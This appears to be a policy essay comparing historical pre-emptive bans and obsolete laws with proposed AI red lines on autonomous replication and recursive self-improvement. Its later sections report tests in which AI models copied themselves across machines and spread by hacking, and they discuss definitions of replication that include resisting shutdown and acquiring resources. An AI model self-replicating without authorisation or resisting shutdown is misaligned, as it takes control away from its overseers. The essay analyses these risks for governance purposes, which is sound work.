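In 1978, doctors in England delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which joins egg and sperm outside the body. IVF gave scientists human embryos to study, and governments had to decide how long scientists could grow them. An American government ethics board proposed a limit of 14 days in 1979, but Congress never made it law. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the same limit in 1984, and Parliament adopted it in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology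 Act 1990. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), a British ethics body, points out that nobody could grow a human embryo for 14 days at that time.

The 14-day limit had a biological basis. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the start of the process that forms organs and tissues, appears at around 14 days. After that point, an embryo can no longer split into twins, according to Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* The Act stops research at 14 days or when the streak appears, whichever comes first. Warnock admitted that another number might have worked, but she wanted one that inspectors could enforce, and "everyone can count up to 14" (BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026)).

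The limit was also a political compromise. Some members of Warnock's committee opposed all research on embryos, and in 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped it, but the bill ran out of time. British scientists' realistic alternative to an early limit was therefore a complete ban.

Warnock's rule is good evidence against the argument from definition. It limited the age of the embryo, whatever method was used to grow it, so it did not matter that nobody in 1984 knew which method scientists would eventually use. The rule is less relevant to the argument from evidence, because Warnock's committee was making a moral judgement about what people owe to an embryo, which no later experiment could have shown to be a false alarm. A ban on autonomous replication depends on a forecast of harm, which experiments can support or undermine.

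### What happened when scientists reached it

For 26 years, the limit barely constrained researchers. In 2016, teams at Rockefeller University in New York and the University of Cambridge kept human embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. Few scientists had previously kept them alive for much more than a week. Both teams ended their experiments to stay within the limit, although American law did not require the New York team to stop. By then, many other countries had copied the rule into their laws or guidelines, and it had become an international norm without a treaty.

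Pressure to move the limit began almost at once. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. It asked countries to discuss the question with the public, and left local law and special review to determine whether any such experiment could proceed. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended a legal limit of 28 days in 2024. In December 2026, the Nuffield Council recommended a maximum of 30 days. Each project would have its own shorter limit, which researchers would have to justify and the HFEA would enforce.

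Parliament has not changed the law. The HFEA's July 2026 meeting papers mention two government bills of interest to the regulator, neither of them about embryo research. The legal limit has therefore stayed in place for ten years after scientists came close to it, whereas the professional guidelines were loosened within five years.

Critics of early bans can argue that this delay has held back useful research. The Nuffield Council thinks that embryo research up to 30 days could improve IVF and reduce miscarriages. The charity PET, which campaigns for fertility patients and research, says that the limit also discourages legal projects that would come near 14 days. On the other side, Right To Life UK, which opposes embryo research, accused the HFEA of preparing the way for removing the limit altogether. If advisers recommend moving a limit soon after scientists reach it, people who accepted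 the research because of that limit have reason to feel cheated.

An agreed red line on AI would face the same pressure, since developers would start asking for exceptions once they could cross it. The embryo limit gave the public time to debate such a request because scientists could not legally cross it. In Britain, that debate has now lasted a decade, which is tolerable for embryo research but a long time to keep a mistaken rule on AI.

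### An embryo without fertilisation

The same Act's definition of an embryo caused more trouble. Parliament defined it in 1990 as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". In 1996, scientists near Edinburgh produced Dolly the sheep without fertilisation, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. Parliament had considered cloning and banned one method, but Dolly was produced by a different one.

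Bruno Quintavalle, acting for the ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, argued in court that the Act did not cover human embryos made by the method used to create Dolly. If he was right, scientists could create these embryos without a licence and keep them for any length of time. The High Court agreed with him in November 2001. Within three weeks, Parliament passed an emergency law that made it a crime to place in a woman any embryo created other than by fertilisation.

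The government also appealed, and in 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the Act had covered cloned embryos all along. The judges reasoned that Parliament had wanted to regulate all live human embryos outside the body and had mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other way to make one. Lord Bingham illustrated the limits of this reasoning by saying that a law about dogs can never apply to cats, but it can apply to an animal that people did not regard as a dog when the law was passed and do now. Parliament removed the reference to completed fertilisation in 2008.

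Both sides can cite *Quintavalle*. Critics of early bans can argue that a definition written by well-advised legislators failed within seven years because it described the only process they knew. Proponents can argue that judges and Parliament fixed the problem before anyone was harmed. But Britain had a court whose ruling bound everyone and a legislature that could act in three weeks, and states that disagree about the meaning of an AI treaty would often have neither.

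Scientific advances are again making the definition hard to apply. Researchers can now make structures that resemble early embryos from stem cells, without egg or sperm. In 2023, a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew one that looked like a 14-day embryo after about eight days in the laboratory, so counting days no longer shows how far such a structure has developed. British regulators have treated these embryo models as outside the Act, but a court that followed *Quintavalle* might decide that a sufficiently complete one is an embryo. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, has said that the mismatch between science and the law calls for more flexible rules (Thompson, in *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*).

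British scientists have followed a voluntary code for embryo models since 2024. According to Starr (2026), the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues proposed an ethical framework for the research in September 2026, in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* Its focus on morally relevant features is a sensible response to *Quintavalle*, because a rule based on what a structure can feel or become would apply regardless of how the structure was made. But such a rule would be harder to enforce than one that requires only counting.

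### The cloning declaration

France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against the birth of cloned babies in 2001, when nobody had cloned a person. Almost every government opposed such births, but the United States, Costa Rica and their allies wanted the treaty to cover the cloning of embryos for medical research as well. Countries that permitted such research, including the United Kingdom, refused. After more than three years, the two camps gave up on a treaty, and the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

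The declaration asks states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Governments that oppose embryo research can read "inasmuch as" to mean "because", which makes every form of cloning unacceptable, while those that allow the research can read it as "to the extent that" and conclude that cloning embryos for medicine is not covered. Opponents of the declaration also objected to the words "human life", which could include an embryo a few days old. Britain voted against the text and continued to license the research.

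Nobody is known to have produced a cloned baby since, but the declaration probably did little to prevent it. Many countries have their own bans, and trying it with humans would be reckless even where it was legal, because most cloned animal embryos die before or soon after birth.

Governments understood what a cloned baby was, and they had agreed that nobody should make one. They failed to get a binding ban because one side insisted on also banning a related practice that the other side valued, not because the ban was premature. Campaigners for AI red lines run the same risk when they put autonomous replication and recursive self-improvement into one prohibition, because the leading AI companies have much more to lose from a ban on recursive self-improvement.

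### A pause that scientists lifted in stages

By 1973, American biologists could insert foreign genes into bacteria using recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. The group admitted that the danger was only potential, but scientists appear to have complied.

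In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the general pause with graded precautions. The more dangerous an experiment might be, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside it. A few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into rules in 1976.

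The rules let scientists collect the evidence they lacked. In one test, government researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978, and within a few years most experiments needed no special approval.

The caution set some researchers back. In 1978, a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to move its work to a British military laboratory because the rules required such high security for human genes. Its rivals at Genentech, a new company, built the gene from chemicals. The rules did not treat the synthetic gene as human DNA, and Genentech's bacteria made insulin first. The episode shows how quickly people find a way around a rule based on a material's origin. The delay was modest, since insulin made this way reached patients in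 1982.

Asilomar was less of a pre-emptive prohibition than the 14-day limit, because the basic technique existed and laboratories could have started the postponed experiments within weeks. That made it easy to say which experiments should stop and to learn from contained ones. Berg's group could also reach nearly everyone able to do the work, most of whom depended on government grants. Autonomous replication now resembles recombinant DNA in 1974 in one respect, which is that researchers have shown the basic ability and can study it in sealed networks. But companies do much of the work on AI, and anyone can download some of the models that replicated.

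### Mirror bacteria

The closest current parallel to the dispute about AI concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth uses only one form of each main type, with proteins made of left-handed amino acids and DNA that is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

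In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence showed it to be safe. They estimated that the capability was at least a decade away and saw this as an opportunity to prevent the risk. Several of them had wanted to build mirror cells. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation had given a group that included some of them $3 million to "design, construct, and safely deploy" such cells (Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). Because some of the scientists were giving up their own project, their warning is more credible than a warning about somebody else's project would be.

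Kate Adamala, the first author, insisted that the forecast did not depend on breakthroughs that might never come. "I can draw you a list of things that need to happen", she said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. A list of known steps is better than a bare possibility, and this one meets part of Nordmann's standard for forecasts. The list is less useful for judging the harm. Nobody can test how a mirror bacterium would behave in an animal or a forest without making one, so that part of the warning rests on inference from mirror-image molecules and known immune systems.

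The most detailed prematurity objection came from Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who is trying to build a mirror-image ribosome, the machine that makes proteins. Zhu (2025) writes that his group needed nearly four years to make one mirror-image protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and that a mirror-image bacterium would require hundreds or thousands of different components, correctly folded and assembled. He adds that scientists cannot yet assemble even an ordinary cell from its parts. Meanwhile, companies and universities are developing dozens of mirror-image molecules as possible drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly.

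Zhu argues that a moratorium on basic research over such a distant danger would justify similar restrictions across biotechnology, physics and computer science. He also says that banning molecular cloning long before it produced insulin would have been premature. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because scientists postponed some of that work in 1974 and still had the insulin eight years later. But they lifted the pause quickly, and Zhu is right that an open-ended one might have done much more harm.

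Zhu does propose a trigger for stricter rules, which few critics of AI red lines do. He says governments should treat the first self-replicating cell assembled from ordinary biological parts as a checkpoint. He thinks a mirror version would be so much harder to make that they would still have time to act. This checkpoint is a much better test than LeCun's cat, because everyone could tell when a laboratory had passed it. But it would leave governments too little time if a successful assembly method can be transferred quickly to mirror-image parts, or if somebody converts an ordinary cell into a mirror cell step by step. Zhu says there is too little evidence that the second route is feasible, but a safeguard against a catastrophe should not depend on his being right.

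The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. Zhu accepts that prohibiting dangerous organisms "should be uncontroversial", and has joined a voluntary effort to prevent their creation. He mainly objects to restrictions on earlier steps, such as his work on a ribosome. Other experts are more dismissive. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, as saying that much of the discussion "remains speculative".

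### A ban in a footnote

Scientists and funders acted before legislators did. At a 2025 meeting at Asilomar, nearly 100 people signed an appeal against creating mirror life, and a UNESCO committee called for a moratorium. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the scientists behind the 2024 warning do not believe anyone is still trying to build mirror bacteria.

Then, in July 2026, the US government stopped federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The ban appears in a footnote to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), as part of a wider prohibition on making biological agents more dangerous. Officials must review the policy at least every four years. The policy does not bind laboratories that take no federal money. It also does not define a mirror organism, so people could disagree about whether the ban covers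 a cell with only some reversed parts. A project such as building a mirror ribosome might also need special review.

The wider policy has drawn fierce criticism. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said that it could be both too loose and too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects that the government had already suspended concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. These complaints are about research that many laboratories already do, whereas the ban on mirror organisms interrupts nobody's experiments. This suggests that the pre-emptive part of the policy is also the easiest to obey.

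The footnote also weakens any claim that the Trump administration opposes early bans on principle. Two months before the president rejected international control of AI, his government refused to pay for an organism that no one can make yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that it may be ten to 30 years away. A funding rule is much weaker than a treaty, though, and Huxiu reports that no government has yet passed a law against the research. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises American officials to start on legislation and treaties now because both take so long.

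Their advice is easier to follow for mirror bacteria than for AI. Evolution cannot turn an ordinary bacterium into a mirror one, and no laboratory will make one by accident while developing a drug, so a funder can recognise the project and refuse it. But an AI model can gain the ability to replicate itself as a by-product of ordinary training. Recursive self-improvement is more like the mirror cell, because a company would probably have to pursue full automation of its research deliberately. However, the scientists who gave up mirror cells lost one line of work among many, while an AI company that gave up automated research might expect to lose to its competitors.

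## Do laws written before a technology matures go out of date?

The cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1996 exposed a flaw in Parliament's 1990 definition of an embryo. Critics who doubt that anyone can define a future AI capability expect a red line to fail in the same way. Their concern is definitional obsolescence, in which a legal definition no longer fits its target because the technology developed differently than expected. Lawyers have recorded many examples, but in several of the best known, the technology was already on sale when lawmakers wrote the definition.

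### How law and technology come apart

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) sorts the legal problems that follow a new technology into four kinds. Lawmakers may need a new law, perhaps a ban. Judges may be unsure how an old law applies. A law may cover more or less than it should. Or it may become obsolete, because people have stopped doing what it regulates, because the facts that justified it have changed, or because it has become too expensive to enforce.

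She illustrates the last two kinds with a rule that bans vehicles from a park to keep it quiet. Driving a silent car that bounced harmlessly off people would break the rule without disturbing anyone, while driving a noisy car that hovered above the grass might not break it. If every vehicle became silent, the rule would have no point.

Legislators can keep some laws from going out of date by thinking harder, but not all. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who gave birth to a child was always also its genetic mother. Bennett Moses points out that nobody drafting a law in 1800 would have had a reason to ask whether "mother" meant the birth mother or the genetic mother.

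Brownsword and Goodwin (2012), in *Regulatory connection II*, use the term "disconnection" for the loss of fit between a law and the technology it covers. Careful drafting can bring this on sooner, as Brownsword (2019) explains in *The Regulation of New Technologies in Professional Service Sectors*. People expect a law with penalties to be precise, so legislators describe the technology as accurately as they can, and a more accurate description goes out of date sooner as the technology changes.

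Walker-Munro writes in *Regulating Disruption and Development of the Disruption Calculus* that a regulator can lose touch with its legal powers or its objectives. One of his examples is the 3D-printed gun, to which Australian criminal law barely applied. Banning the printers would have closed the gap but also stopped all their harmless uses.

### A law about tape recorders

Critics of early regulation often cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Electronics companies had introduced digital recorders for consumers in the mid-1980s. These made copies as good as the original, whereas cassette recordings got worse each time they were copied. The court ruling *Alliance of Artists & Recording Cos. v. Gen. Motors Co* (2018) describes digital audio tape as an "existential threat" to the music industry of the time. The electronics and music industries struck a bargain, which Congress turned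 into law. Makers of digital recorders would pay royalties and install a system that blocked copies of copies. In return, nobody could sue them or their customers over private copying.

The Act covers a machine only if it can copy a "digital musical recording", which the Act defines as an object containing "only sounds" and material incidental to them. A compact disc fits this definition, but a computer's hard drive does not, because it also holds programs.

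In 1998, Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a pocket player that held about an hour of music in MP3 files copied from a computer. Record companies asked a court to stop the sales because Diamond had not paid the royalties or included the copy-blocking system required by the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. A federal appeals court refused in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999), holding that the Act did not cover the Rio because the player copied from hard drives. The lower court had worried that anyone could then escape the Act by passing music through a computer. Judge O'Scannlain conceded that this might be true, but wrote that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole".

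Carmakers later won on the same ground in *Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, Inc. v. DENSO International America, Inc* (Edwards, 2020), a case about cars that copied CDs onto a built-in hard drive that also held other material. The Act has therefore brought copyright owners no compensation for the great majority of digital copying, as Bennett Moses notes.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) treats the Act as evidence against writing rules in advance, saying that the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. But Congress knew about personal computers. Judge Edwards recounts that legislators consulted the computer industry and then replaced a broad term for recordings with the narrow one so that the Act would not cover computers, because the industry would otherwise have fought the bill.

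The Act was also not early, since digital recorders had been on sale for years. It shows how an industry can shape a legal definition to protect its product. AI companies would have the same reason to ask for an exemption for general-purpose models. Such an exemption would make a replication ban nearly useless, because the models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests were general-purpose.

### Stand-ins for the thing that matters

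Winter and Bullock also argue that a regulatory system is hard to change once a government has committed to it. An older American law is better evidence for this claim. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 required the police to get a warrant for an email that a provider had stored "for one hundred and eighty days or less". The police could get older messages with a subpoena or a court order that was easier to obtain.

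The rule made some sense in 1986. Storage was expensive, and people downloaded their messages to their own computers, so a message left with the provider for six months had probably been abandoned. Companies later offered large amounts of free storage, and people kept years of private letters there. The age of a message no longer showed that its owner had abandoned it. In Bennett Moses's terms, the facts that justified the rule had changed.

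In 2010, a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* that investigators had violated the Constitution by obtaining about 27,000 of a businessman's emails without a warrant. The court still allowed the evidence because the investigators had relied in good faith on the Stored Communications Act. In 2016, thirty years after Congress passed the Act, the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant for email of any age, but the bill died in the Senate.

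The European Union's law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) used the way an organism was made as a proxy for how dangerous it was. The 2001 directive defined a GMO as an organism whose genetic material someone had altered "in a way that does not occur naturally" by mating or natural recombination. It exempted mutagenesis, which changes an organism's own genes without inserting foreign ones. Breeders had done this for decades by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping any plants with useful mutations.

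About ten years later, scientists developed CRISPR, a tool that can change a chosen gene precisely. Nobody was sure whether the exemption covered it. In July 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did not, because the exemption, according to the directive's preamble, was for methods with a long safety record. A plant with one deliberate change therefore had to go through the full GMO approval process, while a plant with many random changes from radiation did not, even if both carried the same useful mutation.

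Plant scientists called this over-inclusive. The French farmers' union that had brought the case thought the opposite reading would have been under-inclusive, because it would have exempted a new and powerful method. The two sides disagreed about the law's purpose as much as its wording. If the purpose was to control risky plants, the method used to make a plant was a poor guide to its risk, but if it was to make people prove that unfamiliar methods were safe, the directive was working.

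In 2023, the European Commission proposed treating many gene-edited plants like conventional ones if they had no more than 20 genetic changes. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a reform along these lines in December 2025, more than seven years after the judgment. The Commission's solution again relied on a stand-in, the number of genetic changes.

### Broad wording has its own failures

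In December 2013, the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, agreed to control tools for "intrusion software". They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software by its function, as software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections, and to either take data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside.

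This describes spyware well, but it also describes the code security researchers write to prove that a flaw is real. When the US government proposed rules to carry out the agreement in 2015, researchers objected that they might need an export licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw in its product. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year, citing the legal complications. American officials reopened negotiations, and in 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks.

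This definition was too broad from the start, even though the spyware was already on sale and the researchers had been doing their work for years. Waiting for the technology to exist had not prevented the problem, because the drafters did not know enough about how people used it. A ban on tools for AI replication could be too broad in the same way and stop tests like Palisade's, which need such tools to show what models can do.

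The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty provided for technology that did not exist yet. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit systems for shooting down long-range missiles, which they described as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. They also promised not to develop or test any such system based in space. In an agreed statement, they added that if systems based on "other physical principles" appeared, limits on them would be "subject to discussion" and agreement.

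In 1983, President Reagan announced a research programme on missile defence that came to include lasers in space. In October 1985, his administration reinterpreted the treaty. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the ban on development and testing covered only the kinds of equipment known in 1972, since the agreed statement would have been unnecessary if the treaty already covered lasers. His opponents replied that the word "currently" introduced examples, and that the treaty covered anything built to counter strategic missiles. The Soviet Union agreed with them, as did most of the Americans who had negotiated the text.

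The administration said it would keep to the stricter reading for the time being, and Congress later withheld money for tests that would break it. The Clinton administration formally returned to the stricter reading in 1993. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

The treaty's drafters foresaw the problem about as well as anyone could, but the text was still unclear enough that a government that later wanted the new technology could argue that the treaty allowed it. A clearer clause would have weakened Sofaer's argument, but the United States could still have withdrawn, as it eventually did.

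### The EU's AI Act and computing thresholds

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so a system for ranking job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter hardly any. These categories left out models with no particular purpose, which can write a poem, a program or a job reference. The member states began adding provisions for general-purpose AI in late 2021, and ChatGPT's release a year later made the gap obvious. The final Act, adopted in 2024, has a separate chapter on these models.

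The Commission's draft is a weaker example of premature law than it looks, because the drafters overlooked a technology that already existed. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, in 2020. Legislators also corrected the omission before the law took effect. The draft's outright bans lasted better than its categories. The draft prohibited social scoring by public authorities, and the final text extended the ban to private companies.

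The new chapter introduced a capability threshold that relies on a stand-in. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", and imposes extra duties on its developer, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

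where the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from.

The threshold is based on the assumption that more training makes a model more capable. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which works through a long chain of steps before it answers. Its results improved when it spent more computation on each question. Developers could now make a model more capable by shifting computation from training to use, but the threshold counts only the computation used in training.

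In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the EU's threshold, and turning it into R1 took comparatively little extra training.

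The threshold would be even less useful for finding models that can copy themselves. A model with 27 billion parameters would have to train on about 62 trillion tokens to reach it. Qwen3's developers reported using 36 trillion for that model family, an earlier one from the same company as Qwen3.6-27B. The model that copied itself across four machines in Palisade's test was therefore probably below the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more unremarkable models will exceed the threshold, so it can end up covering models it shouldn't while still missing some it should.

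The Act allows for some of this. The threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new law. These powers make the threshold much safer than the 180-day rule, if the Commission uses them quickly.

### What technology-neutral wording costs

The usual remedy for obsolescence is technology-neutral drafting, which means writing a rule about a function or result rather than a particular device. Bennett Moses uses car brakes as an example. A law that requires anti-lock brakes would exclude any better device. A law that requires cars to stop within a set distance on a wet road would allow any type of brake, but it would still exclude a car that braked more slowly but avoided accidents because its radar warned the driver earlier. Legislators could keep making the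 rule more general until it read "All must act so as to preserve human life", which would cover every future invention but give carmakers no practical guidance.

She advises legislators to choose the most general wording that still works in practice. Sometimes that wording will be quite specific. When Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, the only way to prevent interference was to give each station its own frequency. Engineers later found ways for stations to share frequencies, which weakened the case for exclusive ones. But a vaguer law in 1927 would have left stations interfering with each other.

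The drawback of general wording is that people cannot tell in advance what the law permits. Brownsword and Goodwin describe a tension between flexibility, which lets regulation adapt as the technology changes, and predictability, which people need in order to follow the rules. An AI developer wants to know whether a ban covers a model before spending heavily to train it, but a vague ban leaves that question to whoever interprets the text afterwards.

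Inside a country, courts and agencies can reduce this problem. Bennett Moses wants legislatures to set broad goals and leave the details to expert agencies, which can update them faster. She also wants judges to interpret laws by their purpose, as Britain's highest court did with cloned embryos. In the ABM dispute, no court or agency could issue an interpretation binding on both governments. An AI treaty with broad wording would need a body with that power, or each government would decide for itself what the words meant.

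Even a law meant to be neutral about technology can fail. According to the Senate report that Edwards quotes, Congress wanted the Audio Home Recording Act to be "technologically neutral" about future recorders, but it limited the Act to objects containing only sounds. The intrusion-software rule avoided this flaw by describing what the software did, but that description also covered people the rule was not meant to cover.

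### Early laws that lasted

A list of failed laws is weak evidence of how often laws fail, because lawsuits and scholarship focus on doubtful definitions rather than ones that still work. Bennett Moses notes that most new technology causes no such trouble. For example, traffic laws written before electric car windows existed apply without amendment to cars that have them.

Some early laws have remained usable through much larger changes. She expects rules against the accumulation of market power to treat unforeseen technologies fairly. The main American law of this kind, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits monopolising and agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts have applied it to oil refining, telephones and internet search, though they needed decades of cases to work out what its words meant.

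Data protection is a closer parallel, because lawmakers wrote the rules while the technology was young. In 1981, before the web existed, a Council of Europe treaty defined personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual". The EU's current data protection law, adopted in 2016, uses almost the same definition. The definition has lasted because it describes what people want to protect without mentioning how it is stored. It has also remained vague, and Brownsword calls the notion of personal data "far from clear".

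Two early legal texts on electronic signatures allow a nearly controlled comparison. In 1995, Utah passed a law that gave digital signatures legal force only if they used a particular kind of cryptography and were backed by a certificate from an approved authority. Few people used the system, and the state repealed the law in 2006. In 1996, a United Nations commission finished a model law on electronic commerce. It accepted any method that identified the signer, showed the signer's approval, and was as reliable as the occasion required. More than 80 countries have passed laws based on it or influenced by it. Because the two texts were written only a year apart, timing cannot explain why one lasted and the other did not. The UN text did, however, leave room for dispute over how reliable a signature has to be.

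### Was it the timing or the drafting?

The table separates how early each of the troubled texts was from what went wrong with it.

| Text | What existed when lawmakers wrote it | Main source of the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Email rule (1986) | Email, with little storage | A number of days stood in for abandonment |
| Audio Home Recording Act (1992) | Digital recorders and personal computers | The computer industry got an exemption |
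| GMO directive (2001) | Modified crops, but not CRISPR | The method stood in for the risk |
| Intrusion-software controls (2013) | Spyware and security research | The wording covered both |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Interceptor missiles, with lasers only in research | An ambiguous clause and a government that wanted lasers |
| Draft AI Act (2021) | General-purpose models | The categories relied on intended purpose |

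In half of these cases, the technology that caused the trouble already existed when the law was written. Early timing did the most damage to the email rule and the GMO directive, because both were drafted narrowly and their drafters could not have known about free webmail or CRISPR. When a law uses a number or a method as a proxy for what it is meant to regulate, the two can stop matching, and that risk is greater when the technology is young.

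The drafting therefore did more damage than the timing, though critics are right that the two are connected. Waiting helps only if lawmakers use the time to learn what the wording will cover, and it also gives companies time to acquire products they will want exempted.

A drafter would have less need of a stand-in for a ban on AI replication than for a ban on recursive self-improvement. A replication ban should prevent copies of an AI system from running on computers where nobody authorised them, and that result is fairly easy to describe without naming a method. People have not agreed on what result a ban on recursive self-improvement should prevent, so a drafter would be tempted to use something measurable instead, such as the share of code that AI writes. At Anthropic, that share has risen sharply while people continued to direct the research.

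## Can a ban on autonomous replication be worded so that it lasts?

The published wordings of a replication ban are complicated, though its aim may be simple. Most of them restrict what a system is able to do. Several would make it unclear whether ordinary software practices are allowed, yet would not clearly forbid a dangerous worm.

### The wordings on offer

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), chose the strictest wording. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed ruling out any AI system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covered both exact copies and new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". Because the wording requires assistance as well as approval, telling a model to copy itself and then only watching would not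 meet the condition.

The example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* drops the word "assistance" and would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This wording is ambiguous. If the last phrase applies to the copying, the ban covers any model that could copy itself unasked. If it applies to the development, a company could build such a model as long as somebody approved the project. The text of a treaty would have to specify which meaning applies.

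In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a group of AI researchers including Stuart Russell, who signed the Global Call, proposed a rule about conduct: AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". They set three tests for a good red line: people can define and measure the behaviour, nearly everyone finds it unacceptable, and the rule applies everywhere. They admitted that some of their own red lines, such as those on defamation and discrimination, fail these tests.

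AI companies have used capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards rather than a ban. In its first safety policy, Anthropic (2023) promised stricter safeguards for any model that showed "autonomous replication in the lab". It listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert about two to eight hours. A model would pass a task by succeeding at least once in ten tries, and would reach the threshold by passing half the tasks.

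The number of tries makes a large difference. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, its chance of passing a task is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>10</sup>.

Anthropic counted a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Under that rule, a model that succeeds 6% of the time, as Claude Opus 4 did in Palisade's replication test, would pass a task of that difficulty in 46% of evaluations. A model that succeeds 16% of the time, as Opus 4.5 did, would pass in 83%. Anthropic deliberately set the threshold low to get a warning before a model became reliable. But any law that bans systems "capable" of replication has to specify how many attempts the tester gets.

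### What happened to the companies' thresholds

Anthropic demoted autonomous replication as a trigger and later dropped it, and OpenAI moved it to a less demanding category. Critics of the AI companies point to both changes, which the companies' own documents confirm.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, turned the trigger into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would face more tests, and the company would prepare stronger safeguards faster, but those safeguards would no longer apply automatically. The checkpoint measured general software engineering skill. The main text mentioned replication only in brackets, as an example of an ability that might deserve similar attention, and the May 2025 version did the same. The checkpoint was gone by July 2026, and Anthropic probably removed it when it rewrote the whole policy that February. Anthropic's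 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions replication only in its record of past changes.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) separated self-improvement and replication, which had both been part of the company's "Model Autonomy" category. Self-improvement became a tracked category, with measured thresholds and required safeguards, while replication became a research category, which OpenAI studies but has not tied to a threshold. OpenAI defined replication as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, whether or not anyone told it to. The definition leaves out cases that also use abilities from a tracked category, such as cybersecurity, so it may exclude a model that spreads by hacking, as Palisade's agents did.

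The companies explain these changes as refinements. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought abilities at that level required the stricter safeguards. This is plausible, because one of the five sample tasks was to add an administration page to ordinary web software, which is very different from escaping onto the internet. OpenAI said that its account of how replication would cause severe harm was not yet mature enough for a tracked category. Both companies demoted replication at least a year before Palisade's demonstration, so they were not relaxing a limit that a model had just been publicly shown to exceed. Anthropic removed the checkpoint later, probably about three months before the demonstration.

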